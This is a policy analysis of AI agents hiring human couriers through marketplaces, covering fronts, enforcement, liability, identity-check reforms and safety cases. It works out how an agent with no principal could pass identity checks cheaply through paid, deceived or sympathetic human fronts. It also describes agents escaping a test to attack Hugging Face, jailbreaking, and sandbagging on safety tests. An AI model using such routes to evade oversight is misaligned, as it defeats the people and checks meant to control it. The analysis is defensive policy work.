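The total outlay may therefore matter more than the cost per hire. An agent with no principal needs the $150, plus the money for the errand, before it can make its first hire through a front. Most sellers on the x402 payment system had earned far less than that. An agent whose principal gave it a card avoids this expense because it can use the principal's own account for free.

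The added cost also matters less when the job is worth more. Five dollars is 20 percent of a $25 errand but 1 percent of a $500 one. A front is a poor bargain for moving a single parcel but a very good one for hiring 50 people.

### Paid, deceived and sympathetic fronts

The $150 in the example buys a *paid front*, someone who accepts money knowing that another party will use the account. Didenko's willing lenders and most of the British ones were paid fronts. A paid front may still know very little about the customer. In March 2023 Didenko asked a customer whether any of their programmers were in North Korea. He wrote that he had been "very surprised" to learn the previous year that some of his clients were. If he could not tell which country his customers came from, a front would probably struggle to tell whether a customer was human.

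A *deceived front* passes the check without understanding what the account is for, perhaps believing it belongs to a new employer. A deceived front could cost the agent less than a paid one, but the account may not last as long, because an honest person who notices strange payments is likely to call the bank. Someone whose documents a thief has used is not a front, because that person never passed a check for anyone.

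It can be hard to tell paid fronts from deceived ones. Gerut (2025) reported that Chapman pleaded guilty but claimed she had helped the North Koreans unwittingly. People can also start out deceived, become suspicious and carry on because they need the money.

A *sympathetic front* helps for free. One courier in the Midlands study borrowed his cousin's account at no cost to start paying off his debts. With *F* at zero and the other assumptions unchanged, the added cost per hire drops from $5 to $2.

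An AI agent has no relatives to act as its front, but it might find people who feel attached to it. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, the UK AI Security Institute found that 8 percent used AI for emotional support or companionship weekly and 4 percent daily. Presumably very few of them would open a bank account for a chatbot, but an agent needs only one, and someone who acts out of affection may be less likely than a paid front to report it.

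### A witness, a record and a possible defector

The formula leaves out what a front knows. An agent that pays from its own self-hosted wallet may leave no human witness except the worker. If it uses a front, the front is also a witness, who can describe how the agent made contact, what it asked for and where the payment came from. The front may be committing a crime, which gives them reason to keep quiet at first but to cooperate once the police arrive.

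Fronts can turn on their customers before that. In March 2024, more than a month before the FBI applied for its warrant, somebody using Didenko's name and contact details wrote to a tip line about North Korean programmers and claimed to have their contacts. It is unclear whether the tip helped the investigation, but a supplier who had made money from these customers for years was apparently ready to report them.

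A front can also demand more money. Undocumented couriers told Mendonça and colleagues that they were afraid of losing their income overnight if the account holder raised the fee or stopped lending them the account. An agent that had put its whole budget into one front's account would face a similar risk. The account is verified under the front's identity, so the front could probably lock the agent out by contacting the marketplace or bank and proving their identity again.

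Intermediaries make it easier to find a front, but they also leave records. Didenko's spreadsheet, chats and payments let investigators connect identities, addresses and employers that had looked unrelated. One customer who disliked the service at Didenko's Virginia address had a computer sent on to Chapman, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The delivery instructions linked the two operations.

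People whose identities are stolen can also become witnesses. One of Didenko's customers was using an American's name, and the American received a laptop from a company he had never worked for. He alerted another company that had offered the impostor a job, and it ended the arrangement.

These risks are real but can take years to materialize. Didenko operated for about six years and Chapman for about three, far longer than an errand takes. The police also reached the fronts more easily than the people behind them. When the FBI applied for Didenko's arrest, it still described nearly all the customers it quoted as unidentified. A front for an AI agent might be able to give investigators even less, perhaps only a chat history and a wallet address.

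The risk of being reported also grows with the number of fronts. Suppose, for illustration, that each front independently has a 5 percent chance of going to the police. With 20 fronts, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An agent that makes all its hires through a single client account avoids most of this risk. Buying accounts from a supplier also means dealing with fewer people, but the supplier may keep records.

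## Who would enforce the rules, and against whom?

If a front or a courier reported an AI client, no regulator would be specifically assigned to handle the case. Several authorities each have power over one party involved in the hire, such as the bank, the marketplace or the company that made the agent. But they can punish only people and companies, so they would have to find one that is responsible for what the agent did.

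### Which link can each authority reach?

| Authority | Link in the hire | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN (US), AMLA (EU), FCA (UK) | Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency firms | Fine them and order better checks | Little power over the client or the worker |
| OFAC (US) | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with a sanctioned party | Block property and impose fines | Somebody in the hire must be under sanctions |
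| Consumer regulators and state attorneys general | The marketplace, the agent's maker, or a business that hires through an agent | Sue over deceptive or unfair practices | An honest errand is neither |
| EU AI Act authorities | The agent's maker | Fine it for failing to disclose the AI | The duty covers disclosure, not payment |
| Digital Services Act regulators (EU) | The marketplace | Fine it up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover | Identity duties cover traders, not clients |
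| Police and prosecutors | Anyone who commits a crime, and property linked to it | Arrest, charge and seize | Most serious crimes require intent |
| Card networks | Banks, and through them the marketplace | Fine or disconnect them under contract | No reach over payments that avoid cards |

AMLA, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, will directly supervise about 40 financial firms from 2028. The FCA is Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. None of the authorities in the table is responsible for AI systems that pay people, although some could stretch an existing power to cover them.

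The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and has applied it to gig work. In 2021 Amazon agreed to pay $61.7 million to settle FTC charges that it had kept part of its Flex drivers' tips. A company whose AI agent posed as a human to recruit couriers might face a similar case, even in a state whose disclosure law protects only customers.

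In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models. Its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The EU's code of practice for these models treats loss of human control as a systemic risk, so the AI Office could ask a developer what its model would do with a budget and a marketplace account, though it could not order a marketplace to cancel a booking.

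The Commission also supervises online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Buza and Taha (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that in October it opened formal proceedings against Booking, the travel marketplace. Most freelance marketplaces are probably below that threshold and answer to a national regulator.

Card networks can act much faster than any of these bodies, because they only have to enforce a contract. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped card payments to Pornhub six days after a newspaper column about illegal videos on the site. A marketplace that became known for AI clients with criminal errands could lose card payments in the same way. But the networks have little incentive to intervene before a scandal, because they are building their own payment products for AI agents.

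### What gets a firm fined

Financial regulators usually punish a firm for years of weak controls, long after the payments went through.

| Firm | Conduct | Period | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Bank | Widespread failures in its US anti-money-laundering programme | 2014 to 2023 | About $3 billion, October 2024 |
| OKX | Served US customers without a licence | 2018 to early 2024 | More than $504 million, February 2025 |
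| Payoneer | Handled payments involving sanctioned places and people | 2013 to 2018 | $1.4 million, July 2021 |

TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, among other charges. According to the US Justice Department, the bank left 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024, including all ordinary domestic transfers. A $25 transfer to a courier would therefore have gone through without an automated check. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, equal to about 27 million transfers of that size.

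The case against OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Seychelles, is closer to an AI agent's situation. OKX officially barred Americans, but one employee advised a customer in the United States to enter a random country and made-up digits for an ID number, which an AI agent acting for no person or company could also have done.

Small payments can also lead to a penalty. OFAC penalized Payoneer, a payment company that many freelancers use, over 2,260 payments worth about $800,000 in total, or an average of roughly $355 each. Sanctions law has no minimum amount, so paying $25 for an errand could break it if the AI agent worked for a sanctioned principal or paid a worker in a sanctioned place.

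In each case, the penalty came seven to ten years after the conduct began. No regulator would open an investigation on that scale over one parcel. The fines matter mainly because they frighten other firms into checking customers more carefully, but those firms are still checking the account holder.

### Whom does the courier have a contract with?

Suppose the courier delivers the parcel and is never paid. JURIST names three possible other parties to the contract: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. The agent itself cannot be a party. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, explains that software cannot own property, take on obligations or owe damages under US law. A court therefore has to attribute the agent's actions to somebody else.

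The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts between an individual and an "electronic agent". JURIST's claim that no contract law was written for this arrangement therefore goes too far. The act's official commentary treats the software as a tool of whoever uses it. A federal law from 2000 adds the condition that the software's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

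If the principal approved the errand, that condition is easy to meet and she owes the $25. If she did not, she would probably still have to pay the courier, who can argue that the agent appeared to have her authority because she gave it her account and card. Marketplace terms may also settle the matter, as Upwork's did by making users responsible for whatever their agents do.

If an AI agent hires a courier without acting for any person or company, there may be nobody the courier can hold to the contract. The courier would have to rely on money the marketplace already held, and would have no recourse if the agent had promised to pay later from its own wallet. The agent's developer is unlikely to be the other party to the contract unless it runs the agent itself, as Andon Labs does with Luna.

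A worker whom an agent hires repeatedly might also claim to be an employee, though a single errand would rarely raise the issue. JURIST argues that the claim gets stronger the more exactly software specifies the work, because the worker has less room for judgement. Courts already disagree about human-run apps. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. If the agent has no principal, even a worker with a good claim would have no employer to bring it against.

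### If the errand is a crime

Suppose the parcel belongs to somebody else. In English law, a person who unknowingly carries out a crime is an *innocent agent*, and the law treats whoever used them as the one who committed it. Krook illustrates this with an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, and his wife was not.

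A courier who believes that the parcel is the client's is innocent, like Saunders's wife. If the principal told her AI agent to arrange the theft, she is guilty, as Saunders was. But if the AI agent came up with the theft by itself, neither the courier nor the principal is responsible, and the software cannot have criminal intent.

| | Account holder | Developer | Platform | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
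| **The principal approved the theft** | Guilty | Liable only if it was negligent about a known danger | Rarely liable unless it knew | Guilty only with knowledge |
| **The agent exceeded its instructions** | Probably not guilty, but may have to pay for the errand | Same, and a likelier target for a lawsuit | Same | Same |
| **The agent has no principal** | A front may answer for lending the account | Hard to hold liable under current law | Can close the account | Same, and the easiest person for police to find |

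Workers who suspect a crime and avoid asking about it can still be liable, because a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Platforms have more protection. In the EU, a site that hosts users' posts is generally not liable for illegal ones until it knows about them, and US law shields websites from most civil claims over what users post.

Krook assesses the liability of four parties (user, AI agent, developer and worker) in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. He concludes that the party is clearly liable in only one, that liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and that the party is not liable in nine. These figures make the gap look larger than it is, because when one party is not liable, another party in the same scenario may be. Five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the AI agent, which nobody can prosecute in any scenario.

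The gap in English law is wider than Krook suggests on one point. When a user asks an agent to commit one crime and it commits a worse one of the same kind, Krook, citing a 1985 case, would hold the user responsible for the worse crime if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Prosecutors must now prove that the user intended to assist or encourage the worse crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intent.

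A developer might be negligent if its own tests showed the agent committing crimes and it then released the agent without safeguards. The developer could reply that a user had *jailbroken* the agent, meaning tricked it into ignoring its safety rules. Krook would accept this defence only if the developer could prove who the user was, which would give developers their own reason to identify customers.

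### Should users and workers be liable without fault?

Krook's main remedy is *strict liability*, which holds people responsible for harm without proof that they intended it or were careless. Users and workers would be strictly liable for risks that had become common knowledge. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to society as a whole, as chemical manufacturers can be for pollution. Knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards would be a separate crime that requires intent. Krook also borrows an Australian approach that infers a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, so prosecutors would not have to find a guilty executive.

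For users, Krook draws an analogy with Britain's Animals Act of 1971, under which the keeper of an escaped animal can be liable for the damage it does. Somebody who released an agent and lost control of it would be its keeper. The analogy doesn't settle whether the user must have known that the agent was dangerous. The act makes the keeper of a tiger liable whatever the keeper knew, but the keeper of a dog generally has to have known about the trait that made it dangerous. A user would therefore pay for the first stolen parcel if agents were treated like tigers, but only once she knew that her agent did such things if they were treated like dogs. The act also deals only with compensation, which is a much lighter burden than a criminal conviction.

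There is a decent case for making users compensate theft victims even when the users are not at fault. A user chose to give the agent a card and can set its spending limit and block marketplaces, while the victim had no part in any of this. Criminal conviction is harder to justify, because the user may have had no way to foresee the errand, especially if an outsider slipped the agent hidden instructions. In that case, a conviction would punish one of the victims. Convicting users could also deter people from using agents for ordinary purchases while doing little about a flaw that only the developer can fix.

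The case for strict liability is much weaker for workers. OFAC can hold Payoneer strictly liable because Payoneer can screen its customers against a list of sanctioned people. A courier sees one parcel and two addresses, and has no list of dishonest AI clients to consult. Even careful couriers would sometimes be guilty, so they would sensibly refuse honest errands or charge more for them. Couriers who discovered a crime would also have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the police would lose their best witnesses.

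Krook recognises part of this danger. When the user is unknown, the worker is the only identifiable human, so the police have an incentive to blame them. Strict liability would make that easy. Krook's other suggestion for workers, a fault-based duty to take reasonable care, seems fairer. A worker would breach it by, for example, accepting a huge transfer of money from an agent without asking about it.

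The loss could fall on payment companies instead. No guidance settles who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit, but Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might copy Britain's reimbursement scheme for fraud victims. Under that scheme, the sending and receiving firms split the loss equally, up to £85,000 per claim. A similar scheme for agents would compensate principals for unapproved payments without requiring proof of a crime, but it would not compensate the owner of the parcel.

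### When nobody stands behind the agent

An agent with no principal can lose its money and accounts, but nobody can punish it in any ordinary sense. Krook considers punishing AI agents directly and rejects the idea. If a court banned one copy, somebody could start another, or the agent might already have copied itself. Banning the whole model would also shut down every copy that had done nothing wrong.

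The US government could take an AI agent's money through civil forfeiture without naming a suspect, because it brings the case against the property itself. It must show that the property is linked to a crime and give possible owners a chance to object. The June 2025 case over $225.3 million in stablecoins was a civil forfeiture. An AI agent has no legal standing to object, so if no human claimed its coins, the government could win by default.

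Sanctions may be harder to apply to an AI agent. OFAC's main powers let it block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that OFAC could not sanction the unchangeable smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, because nobody could own or control them. An agent's coins are more like ordinary property, since whoever has the key can spend them. But it is an open question who owns the coins if only software holds the key.

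A forfeiture case over an agent's few hundred dollars would cost far more than it recovered. It would be cheaper for the stablecoin issuer to freeze the wallet, the marketplace to close the account and the hosting company to switch off the server. These steps can stop an agent from hiring again, but only until a copy gets new money and a new account. The only people they might deter are those who would otherwise host such an agent or lend it their name.

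The agent might also hide behind a company. JURIST describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company replaces its staff with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its shares until it has no owners. Authorities could fine or dissolve such a company, so it would be easier to act against than a wallet with no company behind it. If the company had an American bank account, the bank should have the name of a human in charge, whom investigators could question.

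### Hires that cross borders

An agent could run on a server in one country, use an account from a second and hire a courier in a third. Each country's authorities would see only one part of the hire, and a request for evidence from another country can take months. The law can also differ between countries. The EU's disclosure duty, for example, covers an offer to a courier in Berlin but not the same offer to one in New York.

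Governments can enforce their rules against foreign companies that want customers in their countries. The United States penalised OKX although it was based in the Seychelles, and the EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that market agents in the EU. Krook notes that Britain has extended several corporate offences abroad, including failure to prevent fraud and bribery, and expects it to do the same for AI. This approach works against businesses with revenue to lose, but has little effect on somebody who assembles an agent at home from free parts in a country that does not cooperate.

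### What financial regulators said in late 2026

American regulators mostly treated agents as tools that banks use. In November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled with the administration's now-preferred term for AI, gave bank examiners a framework for evaluating the technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Under the framework, a bank's resilience plans may cover outside agents that deal with the bank through its own channels.

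*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general pressed Congress to act in September, after federal banking agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance all year. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and their umbrella group published its own guide to examining banks' AI that month, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

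A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This practical difficulty came up in November at a conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned payments company. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden named consent, disputes and liability among the biggest issues for agent payments, Pinsent Masons reports.

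British regulators came closest to asking who controls an account. In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity and delegated authority (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). Later that month it issued a statement with the competition, privacy and communications regulators on how existing law applies to personal agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). In November the four regulators wrote to ministers that AI companies' engagement with them had "not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

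The FCA issued guidance a week later. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the AI they use, even if another company built it. The maker of an agent that provides payment services may itself need to be authorised, and the FCA said it would use its powers against companies that operate without authorisation.

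The guidance also includes the question of whether firms should accept payments instructed by an AI agent or made from a wallet an agent controls. A British payment company that took this seriously could refuse the agent's $25 even if the account holder had passed every identity check. It would first have to recognise that an agent was paying, and the FCA has left firms to work out how to do that.

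## How much protection would stronger checks add, and at what cost?

Most stronger checks would add a few dollars to the price of an errand for an AI agent with no principal. They would hardly affect an agent that already has its principal's account, unless they required the principal's involvement before the payment went through. Honest clients would bear much of the burden.

### Six reforms and the $25 errand

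The table uses the same illustrative figures as before. A human front costs $150, the agent loses a $100 balance when the account closes, and the account lasts for 50 hires, so the two losses add $5 to each hire. Each row after the first adds one reform to a marketplace that already verifies every client. The costs apply only to an agent with no principal.

| Reform | The principal approved the hire | The agent exceeded its instructions | The agent has no principal | Added cost per hire |
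|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify every client | No effect | No effect | Needs a front | From $2 to $5 |
| Live check at each payment | Principal must take part | Principal may notice and refuse | Front must be available every time | From $5 to $10 |
| Ten hires per verified person | Slows large clients | Limits the damage | Needs a new front every ten hires | From $5 to $25 |
| Require agent credentials | Records the agent's limits | Blocks bookings outside those limits | Needs someone to sign, or poses as a person | $5, unchanged |
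| Make account holders answerable | Encourages tighter limits | Encourages tighter limits | Fronts ask for more money | From $5 to $7 |
| Share warnings between platforms | Little effect | Principal may lose several accounts | Each front is useful on fewer sites | From $2.75 to $5 |

The $2 in the first row is what an agent might pay today if it needs only a 26-cent phone check and still loses its account balance. Verification could raise the cost by less than the table suggests, because some fronts may charge far less than $150. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* describes a RentAHuman task that offered $15 to create an email account and register with a voice or verification service. The task had 15 places and drew 87 applications. People may want more than that to show a passport, but a front who charged $15 would bring the added cost down to $2.30.

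An agent might also forge an identity document instead of using a front. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven products that judge whether such documents are genuine. One met the security target and another met the usability target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. No product met both, so a marketplace would have to choose between letting in more forgeries and turning away more honest clients.

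A live check at each payment does more, because the front has to be there for every errand. The table assumes that the front charges $5 each time. A live check is also the only one of the six reforms that could show a principal an unapproved errand before the agent pays for it. The screen would have to describe the errand, since a request for a selfie next to "Taskrabbit, $25" gives the principal no reason to refuse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a written statement of the terms before two agents commit to a deal, and a cooling-off period afterwards. A cooling-off period suits a large order of computer equipment better than a parcel a courier can deliver within the hour.

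A cap on hires has to apply to each person rather than each account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is about 88 agents per person, so a cap on each account would hardly have limited anyone. A monthly cap slows an agent down without making its errands much more expensive, because ten hires a month for five months adds up to 50, which brings the added cost back to $5. An honest events company that needs 40 stewards on Saturday would have to ask for an exemption, and if companies can get exemptions, an agent's front has a reason to register a company.

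Required credentials for AI agents have the widest gap between the protection they are meant to provide and what a marketplace can enforce. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organisations refuse any customer's agent that is not registered to a responsible legal person, and expects each refusal to push others to register. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) adds that checks must continue after registration, because an agent may switch to another model or new tools. *How to Count AIs* would go further by legally requiring agents to register and businesses to verify them, possibly with joint liability for businesses that fail to do so. A marketplace would then have good reason to look for undeclared agents, but it would still struggle to tell them from people.

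Credentials are more useful against unapproved hires, provided that the marketplace checks the limits on an agent's authority just before the hire is completed. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

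If the law made account holders answerable for what their accounts do, a front who expected a 5 percent chance of a $2,000 penalty might charge another $100. The $7 figure comes from this extra charge. Deceived fronts would not raise their price, because they wouldn't know about the risk. The larger effect would probably be on principals, who would have a reason to set spending limits and block marketplaces that their agents don't need.

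If marketplaces shared warnings, an agent could no longer spread the cost of one front over several sites. An agent that makes 50 hires on each of four marketplaces and loses $100 on each account has an added cost of ($150 + $400) / 200, or $2.75 per hire. If one closure led the other sites to close their accounts too, the agent would do better to use a single site, at $5 per hire. Sharing could also reveal a job that an agent had divided among several marketplaces, none of which could see the pattern alone. But mistakes would spread too. Upwork granted about 30 percent of appeals against suspension in 2025, and under a sharing scheme some of the users who won their appeals could have lost access to every marketplace at once.

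### Why layers do not simply multiply

How much protection these reforms add together depends on whether the checks fail independently. If four checks each let through 10 percent of attempts and fail independently, 0.01 percent of attempts get past all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this arithmetic for layers of computer security and stresses that it must be corrected wherever the layers do not fail independently.

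*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much correlated failures can weaken combined protections. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. With perfectly correlated failures, that rises to 10 percent of cases, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing. The paper is about training AI models to behave safely, but the same reasoning applies to identity checks.

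Suppose, for illustration, that agents make 1,000 attempts to open a client account, and that each of four checks (a phone code, a passport scan, a live selfie and a personhood credential) would let through 100 of them. In 50 of the attempts, a willing person with real documents poses as the client for the agent and passes every check. The other 50 that each check lets through get past it for other reasons, such as a good forgery, and these failures are independent from one check to the next.

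Under full independence, 0.1 of the 1,000 attempts would succeed, or one in every 10,000. With the fronts, the number is:

50 + 950 × (50/950)⁴ ≈ 50.01

Five percent of attempts succeed, 500 times the rate you get by multiplying the four checks' failure rates together. This is because the checks stop nearly all forgers but don't stop fronts, who use their own real identities on someone else's behalf.

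A fifth identity check would barely reduce the 50, even if it caught 99 percent of forgeries. A much cruder check of another kind, such as a system that reads task descriptions, would cut the 50 to 25 if it caught half of the bad ones, whoever had opened the account. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that in research, a less reliable technique can deserve priority if it fails in different circumstances from the others. For hiring, the most valuable additions are probably spending limits, task screening, and an easy way for couriers to report anything odd, because a front's passport doesn't affect any of them.

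Even independent layers of checks protect less than multiplying their pass rates suggests if the agent can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Multiplying the rates also assumes that the agent has to pass every layer, but an agent that can choose between a strict marketplace and a lax one has to pass only the lax one's checks.

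### The cost to honest clients

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half are children whose births were never registered, so probably fewer than 400 million adults lack a document. These adults are concentrated in poorer countries. In Sub-Saharan Africa about 80 percent of adults have an ID, and in nine countries there fewer than 70 percent do. A phone check excludes many of the same people, because 41 percent of adults without an ID say they cannot buy a SIM card.

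Digital credentials would exclude far more people. *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026) estimates that over 2.8 billion people, including 1.8 billion adults, have no access to a digital ID that works online. The World Bank found that where such IDs are available, only about a third of adults have one, and fewer have used it. Eichholtzer also warns that requiring an expensive smartphone shuts out the poorest people, and suggests printed codes as an alternative. Printed codes are easier to provide but also easier to lend, which is a drawback if the checks are meant to stop people from acting as fronts.

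These figures overstate the problem for a marketplace whose clients live mostly in the United States or Europe, where nearly every adult has an identity document. The larger problem there may be checks that reject people who are who they claim to be. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) asked 3,991 people across the United States to photograph their ID and face with their own phones, using five commercial systems. The best system wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of them, three others rejected 14 to 16 percent, and the worst rejected 53.1 percent. One of the five rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average.

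If Upwork verified each of its 784,000 clients with the best of these systems, it would wrongly reject about 82,000 at the first attempt. Many would succeed at the second, but some might leave after failing. Repeating the check at every payment would cause more false rejections. A client who hired 20 people a month and faced the full check each time could expect about two a month. In practice, a repeat check might only compare a new selfie with a stored one, which should fail less often than a check that also reads a driving licence.

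The technology can do better than the 2024 results. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that in a later US government test with 1,632 volunteers, five of 16 systems that match a selfie to a document met all the goals. A regulator that made live checks compulsory could require a system that has passed such a test, but this would not stop a front whose face and documents match.

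Companies also have to store some of the identity data they collect, and it can be stolen. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff overseas to copy the records of nearly 70,000 customers, including images of identity documents. That October the chat platform Discord said that an attack on a contractor might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users. Such thefts harm the people in the photographs and could also make identity checks easier to beat. Suppliers like Didenko already use stolen identities, and every marketplace that starts storing copies of passports adds another place to steal them from.

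### Privacy advocates and regulators

Privacy advocates argue that people should be able to make ordinary payments without leaving a named record. In 2020, FinCEN proposed that financial firms record who owned the self-hosted wallets involved in larger transfers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this would expose much more than the transfers themselves, because anyone who can connect a name to a wallet can read the wallet's whole history on the public ledger.

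Errands can be just as revealing. A marketplace's records may show that a client sent someone to collect a prescription, or needed help moving out of a shared home while a partner was at work. If the marketplace also held the client's verified passport, a leak or a government request would connect these records to a confirmed name.

Financial regulators reply that anonymous accounts benefit criminals most, and that firms can adjust their checks to the risk. In February 2025 FATF revised its standards to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, partly so that poorer people would not lose access to banking. Firms can also restrict who sees the records. Regulators point out that they need a name to return stolen money to its owner.

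Both sides have a point, but the regulators' answer, checking customers in proportion to their risk, works poorly for this problem. A client who spends $25 on a delivery is about as low-risk as a customer can be, and so would be checked least. Platforms would have to treat ordinary errands as suspicious for their checks to hinder an AI agent. The privacy objection is stronger against some reforms than others. Spending limits and systems that flag impersonation jobs don't require anyone's passport, although flagging jobs means reading task descriptions, which also intrudes on privacy.

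Strict rules could also push business towards laxer sites such as humanpages, much as tighter rider checks in Britain pushed some migrants into more exploitative arrangements. Couriers who followed AI clients to an unregulated site might lose escrow and any way to dispute a payment. Pushing some AI clients to laxer sites could still be worthwhile, because it is hard to find a courier quickly on a site with few workers. But RentAHuman's rapid early growth suggests that such a shortage may not last.

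### METR's argument about identity

In 2024, METR, a research nonprofit that grew out of ARC's model-testing team, published an analysis of how AI agents that nobody controls might earn money, obtain computing power and spread. METR argued that the lack of a legitimate identity would not be a decisive barrier for these agents, because human criminals already get around identity checks and a capable agent could do the same.

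At the time, the main obstacle was competence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that took about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and suggested that replication would require tasks lasting weeks. That gap now looks less reassuring. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, August 2026) described METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test onto the open internet. Roughly 700 agents took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident does not show how such agents would handle a passport check, but an agent that can break into computers may not need to buy computing power from a seller who checks identity.

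*How to Count AIs* comes closest to replying to METR, though it does not address METR directly. It proposes a new kind of company that people own and AIs run, with a digital certificate for each action. If the law made registering these companies the norm, sellers of computing power would prefer registered buyers, whom they could sue. An escaped copy of an AI without its own company would be "effectively unbanked".

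This is plausible for large sellers with a reputation to protect. But the article also lists sellers who would rather not know who is buying, and someone willing to act as a front could own the registered company. The reply is therefore a reason to expect that an escaped agent would pay more and have fewer suppliers, but it does not show that the agent would fail.

Another response is to rely less on identity checks. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) note in *Signals in the Noise* that an agent using one of the most capable models has to send each step of its reasoning through a few cloud companies. They consider these companies the most reliable place to detect an AI outside human control. A cloud company could notice strange activity even on an account with a genuine owner. This approach is weaker against an agent that runs its own model on its own computers, because it leaves fewer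 traces for outsiders to find.

### What a safety case could claim

A developer writing a safety case might cite identity checks as one reason its system could not get dangerous help from people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that safety cases may cover only some of the ways a system could cause harm. The developer would therefore have to state whether the argument covers an agent using its principal's account, an agent with no principal, or both. The developer could then make one of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

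The *prevention* claim is the hardest to defend, and it is plainly false for an agent that has its principal's login and card. To test it for an agent with no principal, testers could give the agent $500 in stablecoins, no verified account and a month to get a parcel across town. Consenting volunteers would play the couriers and fronts. A single success would refute the claim. If 100 independent runs all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A model that recognised the test might also fail on purpose. Testers would have to measure separately how readily strangers, rather than volunteers, would agree to help, for example with harmless advertisements.

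The test should include cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that the ability to use it should count as a dangerous capability because coins are easy to exchange for goods and services. Anyone who bases a safety case on the agent having no wallet would need to explain what stops the agent from creating one.

*Delay* is easier to show but may not help much. Testers could run the same errand with and without the identity check and compare the time to the first completed delivery. Didenko supplied one customer with a freelancer account in a day, so forcing an agent to find someone to front for it might delay it by only a day or two. That delay would help only if the developer usually noticed the agent's escape and acted before its first hire, which a drill could test.

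The best argument for stronger checks is probably that they limit how many people an agent can hire. With $1,000 and no need for a front, an agent could pay for 40 errands at $25 each, before fees. If it had to spend $250 on a front and the balance lost with it, it could pay for 30. If each front were also capped at ten hires, it would need two fronts and could pay for only 20. In this illustrative example, checks with a cap halve what the budget buys. To test this, researchers could give an agent ten consenting fronts and count its hires across several marketplaces before the caps and shared warnings stopped it. Limiting the number of hires offers no protection if a single errand is enough to cause the harm.

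The developer can also limit an agent without checking anyone's identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping an agent's total spending and the number of its copies. These caps work only while the developer or principal still controls the agent's resources, so they protect better against an agent that exceeds its instructions than against one that has escaped.

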